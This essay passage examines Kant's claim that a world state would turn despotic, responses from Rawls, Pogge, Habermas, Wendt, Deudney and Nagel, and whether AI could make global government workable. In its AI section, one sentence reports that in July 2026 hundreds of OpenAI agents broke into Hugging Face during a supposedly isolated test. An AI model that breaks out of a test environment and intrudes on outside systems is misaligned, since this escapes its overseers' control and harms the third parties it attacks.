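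Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think the problem is cultural. They argue that a world state, in the words Fang quotes, "tends to eliminate cultural diversity" and fails to take account of the many peoples within it. Fang answers that this confuses two senses of "people", since Kant means the citizens of a state, who need not share a culture. In Kant's view, differences of language and religion are nature's means of keeping peoples apart, and he expects the hatred they cause to give way to agreement as culture advances (8:367). These differences make a universal monarchy harder to build, but that is no reason to expect it to become despotic once built. A ruler who tried to impose one language on everyone would need a great deal of force, but Kant does not make that argument.

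### The loss of rivals

Another explanation draws on Kant's 1780s writings on history, where he argues that outside pressure makes rulers behave better. Fang applies this idea to a world state.

1. A ruler with rivals needs power, and power requires wealth.
2. Wealth comes from trade and industry, which suffer when subjects lack civil freedom.
3. A ruler with rivals therefore has a selfish reason to leave his subjects some freedom, and people who have it can educate themselves and press for reform.
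4. The ruler of a world state has no rivals, so he lacks this reason.

Kant asserts most of this himself. In 1784 he writes that no state can neglect its internal culture without losing influence over the others, and that limits on civil freedom damage trade and so weaken the state abroad (8:27–28). Two years later he calls the danger of war "the sole thing that moderates despotism" (8:120). The idea also fits the end of the passage at 8:367, where Kant contrasts the peace of despotism, which lies in "the graveyard of freedom" and rests on the weakening of all energies, with a peace that rests on their liveliest competition.

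A strength of this argument is that it doesn't depend on size or conquest, since even a small, gentle, freely chosen world state would have no competitors. But it relies on the threat of war, which, as Kleingeld points out, Kant elsewhere blames for curtailing citizens' freedom. In the appendix where he discusses force, Kant says that despotism is the strongest constitution against foreign enemies, and that a state may postpone reform while others threaten to swallow it. A rival can therefore lead a ruler to give his subjects more freedom, but can also give him an excuse to withhold it.

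Whether rivalry between states protects freedom or erodes it may depend on how close the danger is. A king who expects to compete with his neighbours for fifty years gains by letting merchants and universities flourish. If an army is already at his border, he gains more by seizing the merchants' goods and silencing critics. Rivalry would then protect freedom only when the danger is real enough to discipline a ruler but distant enough to let him be patient. Kant does not discuss how states could keep the danger at that level.

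The argument may also count against a league of states. If only the danger of war moderates despotism, a league that ended war would remove that restraint just as a world state would. Kant partly accepts this. He says that the danger of war moderates despotism "still today", and adds that an everlasting peace would be good for humanity only after its culture was complete, "God knows when" (8:121). By 1795 he has a better answer, which gives trade a larger role. He argues that the spirit of trade cannot coexist with war and will sooner or later take hold of every people (8:368). States at peace can still compete for merchants and skilled workers, who may leave a country that treats them badly but could not leave a world state.

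The remaining argument, from peaceful competition, is weaker. Fear of losing taxpayers may restrain a ruler less than fear of losing a war, and Kant's word "sole" suggests that he once thought so too. The premise that wealth requires freedom is also open to doubt, because a government that lives on oil revenue can grow rich without giving its subjects much freedom, and machines that replaced human labour might let others do the same.

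### The decay of public debate

Fang thinks the loss of rivals is only part of the problem. In his view, a world state would also lack the safeguard Kant relies on most, a public that discusses politics and is willing to oppose its rulers.

Kant expects little from institutions alone. He holds that a constitution cannot contain an article that lets one authority in the state resist its supreme commander (6:319). Members of parliament may oppose ministers, but if they do nothing about repeated abuses, he takes this as a sign that the people are corrupt (6:322). He therefore relies on open criticism, and calls freedom of expression "the sole palladium of the people's rights" (8:304), meaning the only thing that protects them. People who can argue in public learn to judge laws, and a ruler who sees that many of them oppose a measure has a reason to drop it.

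Kant expects people to take part in improving their state "partly out of love of honour, partly out of well-understood self-interest" (7:92). Fang holds that both motives weaken in a world state, because its officials are far away and its laws are so general that it is hard to see how they affect anyone in particular. A farmer who would fight a new tax on his own village has less reason to study a global rule on credit, even if the rule costs him more. Eventually only a few intellectuals follow what the government does, and it can ignore them because they can't rouse anyone else. Fang suggests that this may be what Kant meant by the loss of the seeds of good.

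The resulting despotism need not be cruel. Fang compares it to the paternalistic government that Kant calls "the greatest despotism thinkable" (8:290–291), under which subjects wait like children for the head of state to decide how they should be happy. He concludes that even a world state founded voluntarily by republics would be undesirable, because its citizens could lose the habit of governing themselves even if no one forced them to.

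Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for why a world state might fail to reform. It also explains why Kant's devils do not solve the problem, since selfish people check a ruler only if they notice what he is doing to them. Its weakness is that Fang reconstructs what Kant could have said from works that Kant wrote for different purposes over more than a decade, and Kant does not mention public debate in either passage that predicts despotism.

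One passage even seems to count against it. Kant writes that peoples have become so closely connected that a violation of right in one place "is felt in all places" (8:360), and Habermas sees in this an early idea of a global public. Fang answers that worldwide indignation may help prevent wars among separate states, but restraining a supreme power takes much more. He points out that Habermas himself admits no global public sphere exists yet.

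Fang also denies that lively local politics could make up for apathy about the centre. On Kant's theory of sovereignty, local governments have only the powers that the supreme authority delegates to them. This argument holds for a single world state but is less convincing for a state of states, whose members would keep their own parliaments and newspapers. In a federation, the decay would mainly affect the matters that the common authority decided. If those included war or the most dangerous technologies, the loss would still be serious.

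### What studies of local government show

To support his premise about motives, Fang cites *Municipality size, political efficacy and political participation* (McDonnell 2020), a systematic review of studies of local government. The review concludes that citizens of smaller municipalities take a greater part in local politics and have a stronger sense of political efficacy, the feeling that one's own political action can make a difference. Political efficacy includes confidence in one's ability to understand and take part in politics (internal efficacy) and the belief that the authorities will respond (external efficacy).

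In a presentation the year before, McDonnell (2019), in *Political alienation and council amalgamations*, tallied what existing studies had found.

| What the studies measured | Lower in larger municipalities | Higher in larger municipalities | No clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal efficacy | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| External efficacy | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Voting in local elections | 26 | 1 | 10 |
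| Contacting elected officials | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Attending meetings | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Involvement in parties | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The direction is very consistent, especially for efficacy. But this tally does not show how large the differences are, and McDonnell notes that his methods cannot support conclusions about causes. For example, people who like to take part in local affairs may choose to live in small towns.

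These studies cover much smaller differences in size than the one between a town and the world. The municipalities McDonnell plots in his own Australian data have no more than about 200,000 residents. He also describes a rival hypothesis, "large is lively", on which bigger units attract more interest because their decisions matter more and their politics is more competitive. National politics gives this some support, since in many countries more people vote in national elections than in local ones, although each vote counts for less. People may likewise care about a world state, however distant, because it would decide some of the most important issues.

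Institutions may also offset some of the effect. *Local government size and political efficacy* (Andrews, Entwistle and Guarneros-Meza, 2019), a study of councils in Wales, found that residents of larger areas had less confidence in their own political competence (internal efficacy) and less belief that government listens to them (external efficacy). Larger councils that used citizen panels could overcome the disadvantage in external efficacy, but not in internal efficacy. Kant's public needs both, since it has to judge laws as well as believe that someone is listening.

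The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Fang's premise, that larger units tend to lose some participation and their governments have to work to win it back. The evidence does not show that debate would die out in a world state. Most of these studies also count votes and meetings, whereas Kant's safeguard is a ruler's fear of public opposition, which can be strong even where few people attend council meetings.

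### Which explanations depend on eighteenth-century administration?

Kant's own version of the size argument depends more heavily than others on the assumption that a government cannot make its laws effective over very long distances. Modern states have shown that it can. His remark at 6:350 that a universal union could not protect its members has the same weakness. Kleingeld mentions that the philosopher Kevin Dodson answers this remark by pointing to technological developments.

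The conquest reading does not depend on any view about administration, because an efficient empire would violate the rights of annexed peoples as much as an inefficient one. But it gives no reason to fear a world state that peoples join freely. The argument from lost rivals depends on the economic conditions of Kant's century. It assumes that rulers can become rich only if their subjects are free to work and trade, and it holds as long as that is true.

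The argument about public debate depends only partly on the conditions of Kant's time. News no longer takes months to cross the world, but Fang doubts that technology can overcome people's lack of interest in remote affairs. He points out that governments have more motive and more resources than individuals to use new tools, and that they can use them for social control. Better communications could therefore make a world state easier to run without making its citizens more willing to challenge it.

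## How do cosmopolitans since Kant choose between a world authority and many states?

Cosmopolitanism is the view that every person counts equally, whatever state they belong to. Mikalsen (2019) explains it through three features that the philosopher Thomas Pogge finds in all its moral versions: individual people, rather than groups such as nations, are what ultimately matter; every living human being matters equally; and each person must treat everyone else as mattering, including people in other states.

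Someone can accept cosmopolitanism and still not know which institutions to build. Suppose factories in one country poison a river and fishermen in the next country fall ill. A cosmopolitan thinks the first government must take the fishermen's health as seriously as that of its own citizens. A river authority with power over both countries might achieve this, but so might a treaty, or a conscientious government that regulated its own factories. Choosing among these requires judging how people with power will behave, and cosmopolitans disagree about that as much as anyone.

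Mikalsen therefore sees no necessary conflict between moral cosmopolitanism and a legal order of sovereign states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), even cosmopolitan liberals have not taken their moral view to require a world state. Charles Beitz, for example, gives state boundaries only "derivative significance", yet rejects a national government enlarged to cover the globe. Some writers do argue that moral cosmopolitanism requires a world state, including Pavel Dufek, who makes this claim for a strong form of the view. In *Cosmopolitismo*, Pogge distinguishes four kinds of cosmopolitanism and separates the legal kind from cosmopolitan views about social justice and ethics.

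### Rawls's use of Kant's objection

The American philosopher John Rawls is not a cosmopolitan in this sense, since the members of his international order are peoples, each with its own government. But many cosmopolitans developed their views by arguing with him. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he says he follows Kant in rejecting a world government, which he defines as "a unified political regime with the legal powers normally exercised by central governments". He thinks it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. Kant had expected a universal monarchy to become despotic and then collapse into anarchy. Rawls turns these two stages into alternatives, so on his account a world government too weak to be despotic would also fail.

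Rawls proposes a society of peoples, some of them decent but not liberal. Each people keeps its own government and may form associations and federations with others. The society's organisations could condemn serious injustice within any member's borders and, in grave cases, impose sanctions or intervene by force.

Kleingeld calls Rawls's appeal to Kant a "short-cut", because it spares him a discussion of whether a world federation would be desirable. Kant's warning at 8:367 concerns universal monarchy, and Rawls defines world government only as a central regime, so Rawls's objection to world government does not apply to a federation with limited powers. It also does not protect anyone from the organisations he accepts, although he allows them to act in every people's domestic affairs. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge objects that Rawls's principles do nothing to limit economic inequality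 between peoples. A child's prospects would then still depend heavily on where she was born, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that all persons count equally.

### Pogge and the question of divided sovereignty

Pogge wants liberals to leave behind "all-or-nothing debates about world government". In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) proposes spreading governmental authority over several nested levels of territory, and hopes that people's loyalties will spread in the same way. He expects this to improve the prospects for peace, reduce severe poverty and oppression, strengthen global democracy and slow ecological damage. For the disputed fishing ground, a world body might set the total catch and a regional body might divide it, while each country would license its own boats and the port towns would run their harbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,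 Pogge later gives the world level its own means of enforcement and the final say in some areas, while states keep the final say in others.

This arrangement is also his best answer to the fear of despotism. Someone who seized power at the top would control catch limits and a few other matters, but others would control the police, the schools and most of the taxes. Citizens would still have governments close enough for them to follow, which eases Fang's worry that public debate would decay.

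Dividing sovereignty among levels of government becomes difficult when two levels claim authority over the same question. Suppose a port town dredges its harbour and the regional body objects that dredging destroys a spawning ground. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that sovereignty cannot be divided, because someone has to decide which level has authority. Unless a central authority can enforce that decision, he thinks, states fall back into a state of nature. But if it can, it is the sovereign, and the other levels have only the powers it lets them keep.

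Kant seems to side with Tännsjö. He rules out a constitutional right to resist the supreme commander (6:319) because whoever could limit the commander would need at least as much power and would then be the supreme commander himself. If we extend this argument to a union of states, members with a right to resist the common authority have formed only a league, and those without that right have become provinces, which leaves no room for Pogge's middle position. Yet Kant's republic has separate powers, so he accepts that different bodies can do different jobs under one constitution, and denies only that two of them could both have final authority on the same question.

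Experience since Kant suggests that people can live under law without settling who has final authority. Since 1974 Germany's constitutional court has claimed a right to review European law, while the European Court of Justice holds that its own rulings prevail. In 2020 the German court declared that one of those rulings, on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, did not bind Germany. The bank explained its reasoning further, the purchases went on, and neither court gave up its claim. In the United States, a similar uncertainty about whether a state could leave the Union ended in the Civil War, because neither side in 1861 could leave the question open as the two courts did. Divided sovereignty may therefore be least reliable on matters that states are prepared to fight over.

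*Sovereignty and Global Justice* endorses Pogge's federation only with modifications, because popular sovereignty requires two things of global institutions. Citizens need channels of communication through which they can form a common will, and individuals must willingly accept membership in the same polity.

### Democracy above the state

David Held and Daniele Archibugi, who developed cosmopolitan democracy, begin with the problem that governments aren't accountable to the people abroad whom their decisions affect. For example, a central bank's decision on interest rates can put people out of work in countries where nobody voted for the government that appointed the bankers. Archibugi uses the term "democratic schizophrenia" for a state that behaves democratically at home and undemocratically abroad. Held thinks that a globalised economy, international law and military alliances have already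 ended indivisible sovereignty, so democracy must extend to the levels where officials now exercise power. His long-term proposals in 1995 included a global parliament, an international criminal court, the demilitarisation of states and a guaranteed annual income for everyone.

Held and Archibugi can reply to Kant that unaccountable global power already exists, and that elections and courts are the known remedy. But a world parliament would be very remote from its voters. If it had 800 members, each would represent about ten million people. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law, rejects the idea as unwieldy and relies on networks of national officials, such as regulators and judges, who cooperate across borders.

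The political theorist William Scheuerman raises the deeper objection that some of these proposals copy the core attributes of a state and so implicitly bring back the world state. Held's plan is open to this charge, because states that had disarmed could not resist a global parliament that exceeded its powers.

Habermas once criticised Kant for settling for a league, but later proposed a world organisation without a world state. In *The Divided West* (2004) he limits a reformed United Nations to two tasks, keeping the peace and protecting basic human rights. Large powers, including regional unions such as the European Union, would negotiate over the economy, energy and the environment. States would keep their armies and lend them to the world organisation when it needed to act.

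Habermas thinks the two tasks are narrow enough for the world organisation to be legitimate without a worldwide electorate. Almost everyone already condemns wars of aggression and mass atrocities, and this shared outrage can support a body that acts against them. Taxes and welfare, by contrast, need citizens who feel responsible for one another. In his view, the organisation's limits also protect against despotism, because it would not govern everyday life and would have no army of its own.

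The limits may not hold, because a government that lets its people starve violates their basic rights, and anyone trying to stop it soon has to discuss debt, land and trade. The organisation also depends on borrowed armies, so it is weakest in a conflict with one of its strongest members, which is where Kant would most want common law.

### Wendt's inevitable world state and Deudney's mutual restraint

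Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, predicts a world state rather than proposing one. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society, and he guesses that one will cover the world within 100 to 200 years. He cites an estimate that the earth had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 today.

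Wendt argues that states that cannot trust one another compete for better weapons, so war becomes more destructive and each state finds it harder to protect its own people. He concedes that this is not enough to produce a world state, because nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. He therefore adds a struggle for recognition, in which people and states want others to acknowledge them as having rights. A powerful neighbour's promise not to attack does not satisfy this desire, because the neighbour could break it. Only an authority that can enforce the promise makes recognition secure, and Wendt thinks pressure from weaker states and individuals will eventually bring even the great powers to accept one.

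Wendt's world state needs a binding procedure for decisions about force, but it need not look like a national state. It could leave culture and the economy to its members, use national armies, and have no single leader. Wendt thinks the European Union is already close to this on a regional scale, and that a completed version extended to everyone would be a world state.

He accepts that such a state could be despotic, but argues that despotism would not be the final stage, because people who lacked equal recognition would keep struggling for it. He adds that separate states already exercise a kind of despotism over outsiders, and asks to whom the United States is accountable for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. This is a fair objection to comparing a bad world state with an ideal system of separate states.

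Wendt's reassurance about despotism is much weaker. A tyranny that lasted five hundred years would count in his theory as a temporary stage. He supposes that if the Axis powers had conquered the world, their subjects would either have revolted and broken up the empire or have won recognition from it. He doesn't consider that they might have revolted and lost, even though he gives his world state the means to prevent secession and thinks that people can regard even a dictatorship as legitimate. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Vaughn Shannon also appeals to human agency to deny that a world state is inevitable.

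The American political scientist Daniel Deudney supplied much of Wendt's material argument. He compares states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs, because one attack can now destroy them. But in *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that people need protection from two dangers, the anarchy of unrestrained states and the hierarchy of an unrestrained ruler. He calls his remedy "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another so that nobody can dominate. His main historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the states had their own militias and the central government had limited powers and a small army.

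In 1946, Einstein wrote that a world government should have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". Deudney would rather have nuclear states limit and inspect one another's arsenals than hand them to a central authority. He regards a hierarchical world state as impractical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and thinks mutual restraint can end anarchy without risking despotism, since a tyrant would have no single office to capture.

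Deudney's best example, the United States before the Civil War, ended in a war over slavery and secession, in which the armed states fought one another and the central government emerged stronger. Mutual restraint also does little if one member becomes much stronger than the rest combined, because the others can hardly enforce their right to limit it. Wendt and Deudney each identify a real weakness in the other's position. Wendt would say that this imbalance is why the restraints must eventually become a state, and Deudney that a state would only make the imbalance permanent.

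### Nagel on beginning with unjust power

The writers discussed so far hope to make global power acceptable from the start. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, doubts that this is possible. He argues that people owe one another socioeconomic justice only as members of a state, because the state imposes laws on them by force and in their name. Outside a common state they still owe one another relief from extreme suffering and respect for basic rights, but not economic fairness. If he is right, full global justice requires a global sovereign.

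Nagel suggests that a legitimate global authority may have to begin with global institutions that are effective but illegitimate. National states generally began as concentrations of power, and their subjects only later demanded rights and representation. Similarly, powerful governments might create global institutions to serve their own interests, and the people subject to those institutions could then contest and reform them. Kant likewise expected civil society to begin by force, though he forbade anyone to force existing states into a union.

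One objection to Nagel is that such power may never be reformed. National states reformed partly because kings who needed money for wars often had to bargain with the subjects who could provide it. Nagel's comparison with these states leaves out this pressure, which a global ruler with no rivals to fight would not face. Reform could still happen, since revolts and divisions among officials can also change a regime. But if Nagel is wrong, the mistake might be permanent, whereas people who wait for a better beginning can still change their minds.

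Others deny that justice requires a sovereign. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that international organisations can create duties that go beyond humanitarian aid even though none of them is a state. *Justice, authority, and the world order* accepts Nagel's link between justice and political authority for the sake of argument, and concludes that the World Trade Organization (WTO) already has enough authority to be judged by standards of justice.

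The legal scholar B. S. Chimni goes further and describes the WTO, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and similar bodies as a "nascent global state" that serves rich countries and owners of capital. If he is right, the unjust beginning has already happened, but in several separate institutions, so people can contest each one without confronting a single world power.

### Four tests for a world authority

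These writers disagree about who should rule, but they answer Kant with similar safeguards. Four tests follow from these safeguards. Most of the writers could accept the tests, which apply to any world authority, however narrow.

One test of an authority is whether a member can leave without suffering more harm than it can bear. Kant's congress of states allows this. Wendt would object that a state that leaves a disarmament agreement can rearm, so a right to leave might defeat the purpose of some authorities. Leaving a fisheries body does much less harm. An authority that cannot safely let members leave needs to do better on the other tests.

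**Separation of powers** can be tested with two questions. Do the people who make the rules also apply them? Do courts, money or armed force remain outside their control? The first question comes from Kant's idea of a republic, and the second from Pogge and Deudney.

One way to judge a world authority or a system of states is by whether the people a decision affects, and not only their governments, can contest it before someone able to change it. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that freedom requires protection from arbitrary power, even when those who hold it choose not to interfere. Held's parliament and Habermas's critical public are two attempts to provide that protection.

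**Reversibility** is a test of whether the authority can undo a mistake before the harm becomes permanent, and whether its members can undo the authority itself. Nagel's proposal depends on this test more than any other, because he accepts unjust institutions only if people can later reform them.

An authority could pass all four tests and still be unjust, since it could adopt foolish or selfish policies. The tests concern whether people could discover and stop such policies.

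### The tests applied to the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council is the closest thing today to a world authority on war and peace. It has fifteen members, and its decisions bind every UN member state. Five members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto a resolution.

The Council does poorly on exit. The UN Charter has no clause on leaving, although Indonesia announced its withdrawal in January 1965 and came back the following year. Even a state that left would remain within the Council's reach, because the Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as necessary to keep the peace.

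The Security Council's record on separation of powers is mixed. The Council decides that something threatens the peace and chooses the sanctions, and committees of the same fifteen states then pick which people and companies to list. Kant would call this a despotic use of power. Power is better divided between the Council and national governments, since the Council has no army or police and depends on governments to freeze accounts and send troops.

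The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, shows how hard it was to contest a decision of the UN Security Council. In October 2001 a Council committee put him on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He had seen no evidence and had no UN court to appeal to, and he could ask for removal only through a government willing to take up his case. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's freeze on his assets because he had had no chance to defend himself. The court claimed no power over the Council's list, so European governments had a binding order from the Council and a judgment against carrying it out.

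On Tännsjö's view, that conflict should have led back towards lawlessness. Instead, the Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests from people on the al-Qaeda list, partly in response to challenges of this kind, and the committee removed Kadi in 2012, although nobody had settled whether the Council or the Court was supreme. The Court could protect him because the Council did not control it. In a single world legal system headed by the Council, he would have had no independent court to appeal to.

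How easily the Security Council can reverse a measure depends on whether the resolution sets an end date. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 without one, so lifting them required a new resolution that any permanent member could veto. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions during the 1990s, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, and the main trade sanctions lasted until 2003. In many later cases the Council has set a date on which a measure lapses unless it votes for renewal. One permanent member can then end a measure that the others want to keep, as Russia did in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

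## Could AI make a world state governable, and would that remove the danger?

Kant claims that laws lose force as a government's borders extend (8:367), but this depends on the officials who carry the laws out. AI systems could do much of these officials' work, or monitor the officials, and so make a world state much easier to run. That wouldn't necessarily make the state less despotic, since weak administration hinders bad orders as well as good ones.

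### How an order weakens on the way down

Suppose a world government forbids farmers to drain wetlands, and the order passes through seven levels of officials before it reaches the inspector who visits the farm. At each level an official has to interpret the order and may misread it, soften it for a friend or neglect it. The economist Oliver Williamson modeled this loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why companies don't grow without limit. If each level passes on a share *r* of what the level above intended, the share that arrives after *n* levels is *rⁿ*.

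| Route | If 90% survives each level | If 99% survives each level |
|---|---|---|
| Down two levels | 81% | 98% |
| Down seven levels | 48% | 93% |
| Down eight levels | 43% | 92% |
| Down seven levels and back up as a report | 23% | 87% |

The last row matters because the central government can't correct a failure it never hears about, and reports of the failure have to pass through the same offices that caused it.

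These percentages are only an illustration. Nobody can measure how much of an order survives, and offices don't all lose the same share. Governments can also bypass their own hierarchies. Officials in the capital can learn about a drained wetland from a lawsuit or a newspaper report, without the information passing through any of the seven levels.

The arithmetic also supports Kant's objection less than it seems to. If each official supervises ten others, a population ten times as large needs only one more level. The world has about six times as many people as India, so a world state would need at most one more level than India. At 90% per level, adding an eighth level lowers the share only from 48% to 43%. If a world state would be governed much worse than India, its longer chain of command is probably not the main reason.

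AI could pass orders on more faithfully or make some of the levels unnecessary. Cutting seven levels to two would raise the share that gets through from 48% to 81%, even if each level still passed on only 90%. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive's commands lose fidelity at each step, and that thousands or millions of AI agents would soon obey him in unison. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University quotes him at length and criticizes his view as a misunderstanding of bureaucracy.

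### Disagreement and local knowledge

An order can be transmitted accurately and still be wrong for the place that receives it. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore treat the size of a country as a trade-off. A larger country spreads the cost of its government over more taxpayers, but its people also want more varied things from that government.

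Suppose a single world government would impose a loss of 20 on its citizens because its policies differ from what many of them want, and dividing the world into two states would halve this loss to 10. If each government costs 15 to run, the loss and running costs total 35 with one state and 40 with two, so one state is better. If AI lowers the cost of running each government to 5, the totals are 25 and 20, so two states are better. A second government is worth having whenever it reduces the loss by more than it costs to run, which is more likely when governments are cheaper.

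AI could make a world state easier to run, but it could also weaken the case for one, because a country of two million people could afford a tax office as good as India's. On the other hand, independence would become more expensive if every country needed its own cutting-edge AI to defend itself. AI could also reduce disagreement inside a large state by tailoring schools or benefits to each region. But a world state would still overrule whoever disagreed on decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether to allow a technology that could harm people everywhere.

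In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy relies on never takes the form of statistics that a planner could collect. It consists of what people know about a particular time and place, as when a shipper knows that a half-empty steamer is about to sail. A government that decides everything from the centre does so without this knowledge, even if its officials are honest.

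AI may solve part of this problem. In the Knight essay's example, paperwork in a Nebraska field office might matter only when someone combines it with statistics from Florida and national figures held near Washington. Language models are good at making such connections, but only with information someone has recorded. A government could also have AI interview every farmer about his fields, but a farmer who suspects his answer will decide his taxes has a reason to lie.

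Because of this local knowledge, distortion in a hierarchy is sometimes justified. An inspector is right to quietly ignore the wetland rule on a farm where it would flood the neighbours, even though he is failing to pass on the order. A hierarchy that transmitted 99% of every order would remove his discretion along with the corrupt inspector's.

### What AI could take over from officials

AI would most clearly help a world state govern by making monitoring easier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems support authoritarian practices, reports that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of maintaining large-scale surveillance. A world state could use the same tools to monitor its own officials. For example, a ministry that used to audit one land registry in a hundred could have software read every entry in all of them.

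AI could also help with translation. The branches of the American armed forces use such different vocabulary that the Department of Defense runs a programme to agree on common terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that language models will translate between the branches very well, although smooth translation can hide real differences in how each branch operates. A government of eight billion people would gain far more from translation than an army does.

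AI could bring a world state closer to Kant's idea of law in casework, the individual decisions on permits, benefits and taxes that fill most officials' days, because software could treat like cases alike in every province. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers how far AGI could replace officials' discretion. It also mentions a case that shows how little a good system may change by itself. A tax department's model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the findings.

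Bullock and colleagues fear two opposite results. AGI could produce a "despotic Leviathan" with unprecedented powers of surveillance, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses authority because private groups have AGI too. Subjects, too, can use AI to hide income or organise protests. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, that social media helped both protesters and governments, and that she expects AI to do much the same.

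Three obstacles would remain even if AI did all of this well. One is that people disagree about goals. The Knight essay quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Recht as saying that "you can't optimize a trade-off." In the 1930s, for example, officials of the American Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A computer can estimate what each policy would do, but someone still has to decide which goal matters more.

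False data is another obstacle. Under Mao, Chinese provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Officials today who know an AI system will judge them by their documents can write the documents to suit it.

The last obstacle is that AI agents may not follow instructions. All the gains in the table assume that they do. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during what should have been an isolated test. If every office in the world runs the same model, a misreading of a law could also affect all of them at once. When a provincial governor misunderstands a law, only one province suffers, and comparison with the others helps to expose the error.

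### Police AI in China

The best evidence that AI strengthens a government's control of its people comes from facial recognition, an early and fairly simple technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied the technology in China from the early 2010s. They combined a database of local unrest, police procurement contracts and records of the software that AI firms developed.

Beraja and colleagues found that places with unrest bought more facial-recognition AI, and most of the increase came in the quarter right after the unrest. Such places might also differ in other ways that lead to police spending, so the researchers checked the result using weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but is unlikely to change how much AI the police want for other reasons. They found similar results when they looked only at the unrest that weather could explain.

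They then found that the same protest-prone weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. AI that other government agencies had bought made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible. Police who bought more AI later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They measure unrest with GDELT, a database of events compiled from news reports. Police who control a town well may prevent protests but may also keep them out of the news, so the comparison can't fully distinguish fewer protests from less coverage of them.

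Kant expected a ruler who restricted freedom to lose trade and influence abroad (8:27–28). The study found that firms that won a contract from police in a place with recent unrest produced 48.6% more software within two years, including software for ordinary commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, repression created demand that helped the industry grow. That doesn't show that a whole economy would do as well under repression, and these firms also had foreign buyers, which would not exist under a world state.

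### Does censorship blind the censor?

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, question the assumption that autocracies gain more from AI than democracies do because no court or parliament slows them down. Other researchers have found specific reasons to doubt it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that dissidents are rare. In a city of a million people with 100 real threats to the regime, a system that judges 99% of people correctly would catch 99 of the 100, but it would also flag almost 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be a real threat. The police could investigate everyone flagged and make enemies of thousands of loyal citizens, or raise the threshold for flagging and miss real opponents. They conclude that no amount of computing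 power can change this arithmetic.

That conclusion is too strong. At 99.99% accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people along with nearly all the real threats, and the police could check them all in an afternoon. AI could also do the checking. Better systems would make the dilemma much milder, so the important question is whether a repressive state can get systems that accurate.

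The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that repression limits how well AI can help a state control its people. People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so the state has less information about them to train its AI on. In an experiment using Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censoring as repression increased, especially during political crises, and that adding more data didn't easily fix the problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes a related danger. Any AI can reinforce its own errors, and an authoritarian state has fewer open critics to point them out.

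Yang finds that free countries help censors elsewhere, because AI can learn from what people there write openly. A world despotism would have no free countries to learn from. It would inherit old archives, but these would become less useful as people invented new jokes and code words. On this account, a repressive world state would understand its subjects less well than a repressive country does today, at least if it relied only on their public words.

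During the pandemic, China's health code app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and red could mean confinement at home. In 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of angry bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban, and on 7 December the government announced a broad easing of its restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as proof that automated control produces instability. But the government kept its power after giving way on the policy and detaining some of the protesters.

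They draw a similar lesson from Iran, where cameras that detect women without the required head covering did not stop many from going without it or prevent mass protests in January 2026. The regime survived that uprising by shooting people, and may have killed more than thirty thousand. These cases suggest that current AI cannot replace force, but not that a government has to know what its people think to rule them. During Mao's famine, false information led to millions of deaths, yet the party stayed in power.

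Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for finding a suspect the police have already identified. That fits with the study of Chinese police, whose cameras may have made protest riskier without helping the police predict who would protest. Citizens may also censor themselves because they overestimate what the cameras see, although this self-censorship can end suddenly once people learn how often the system fails.

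### A public that doesn't take part

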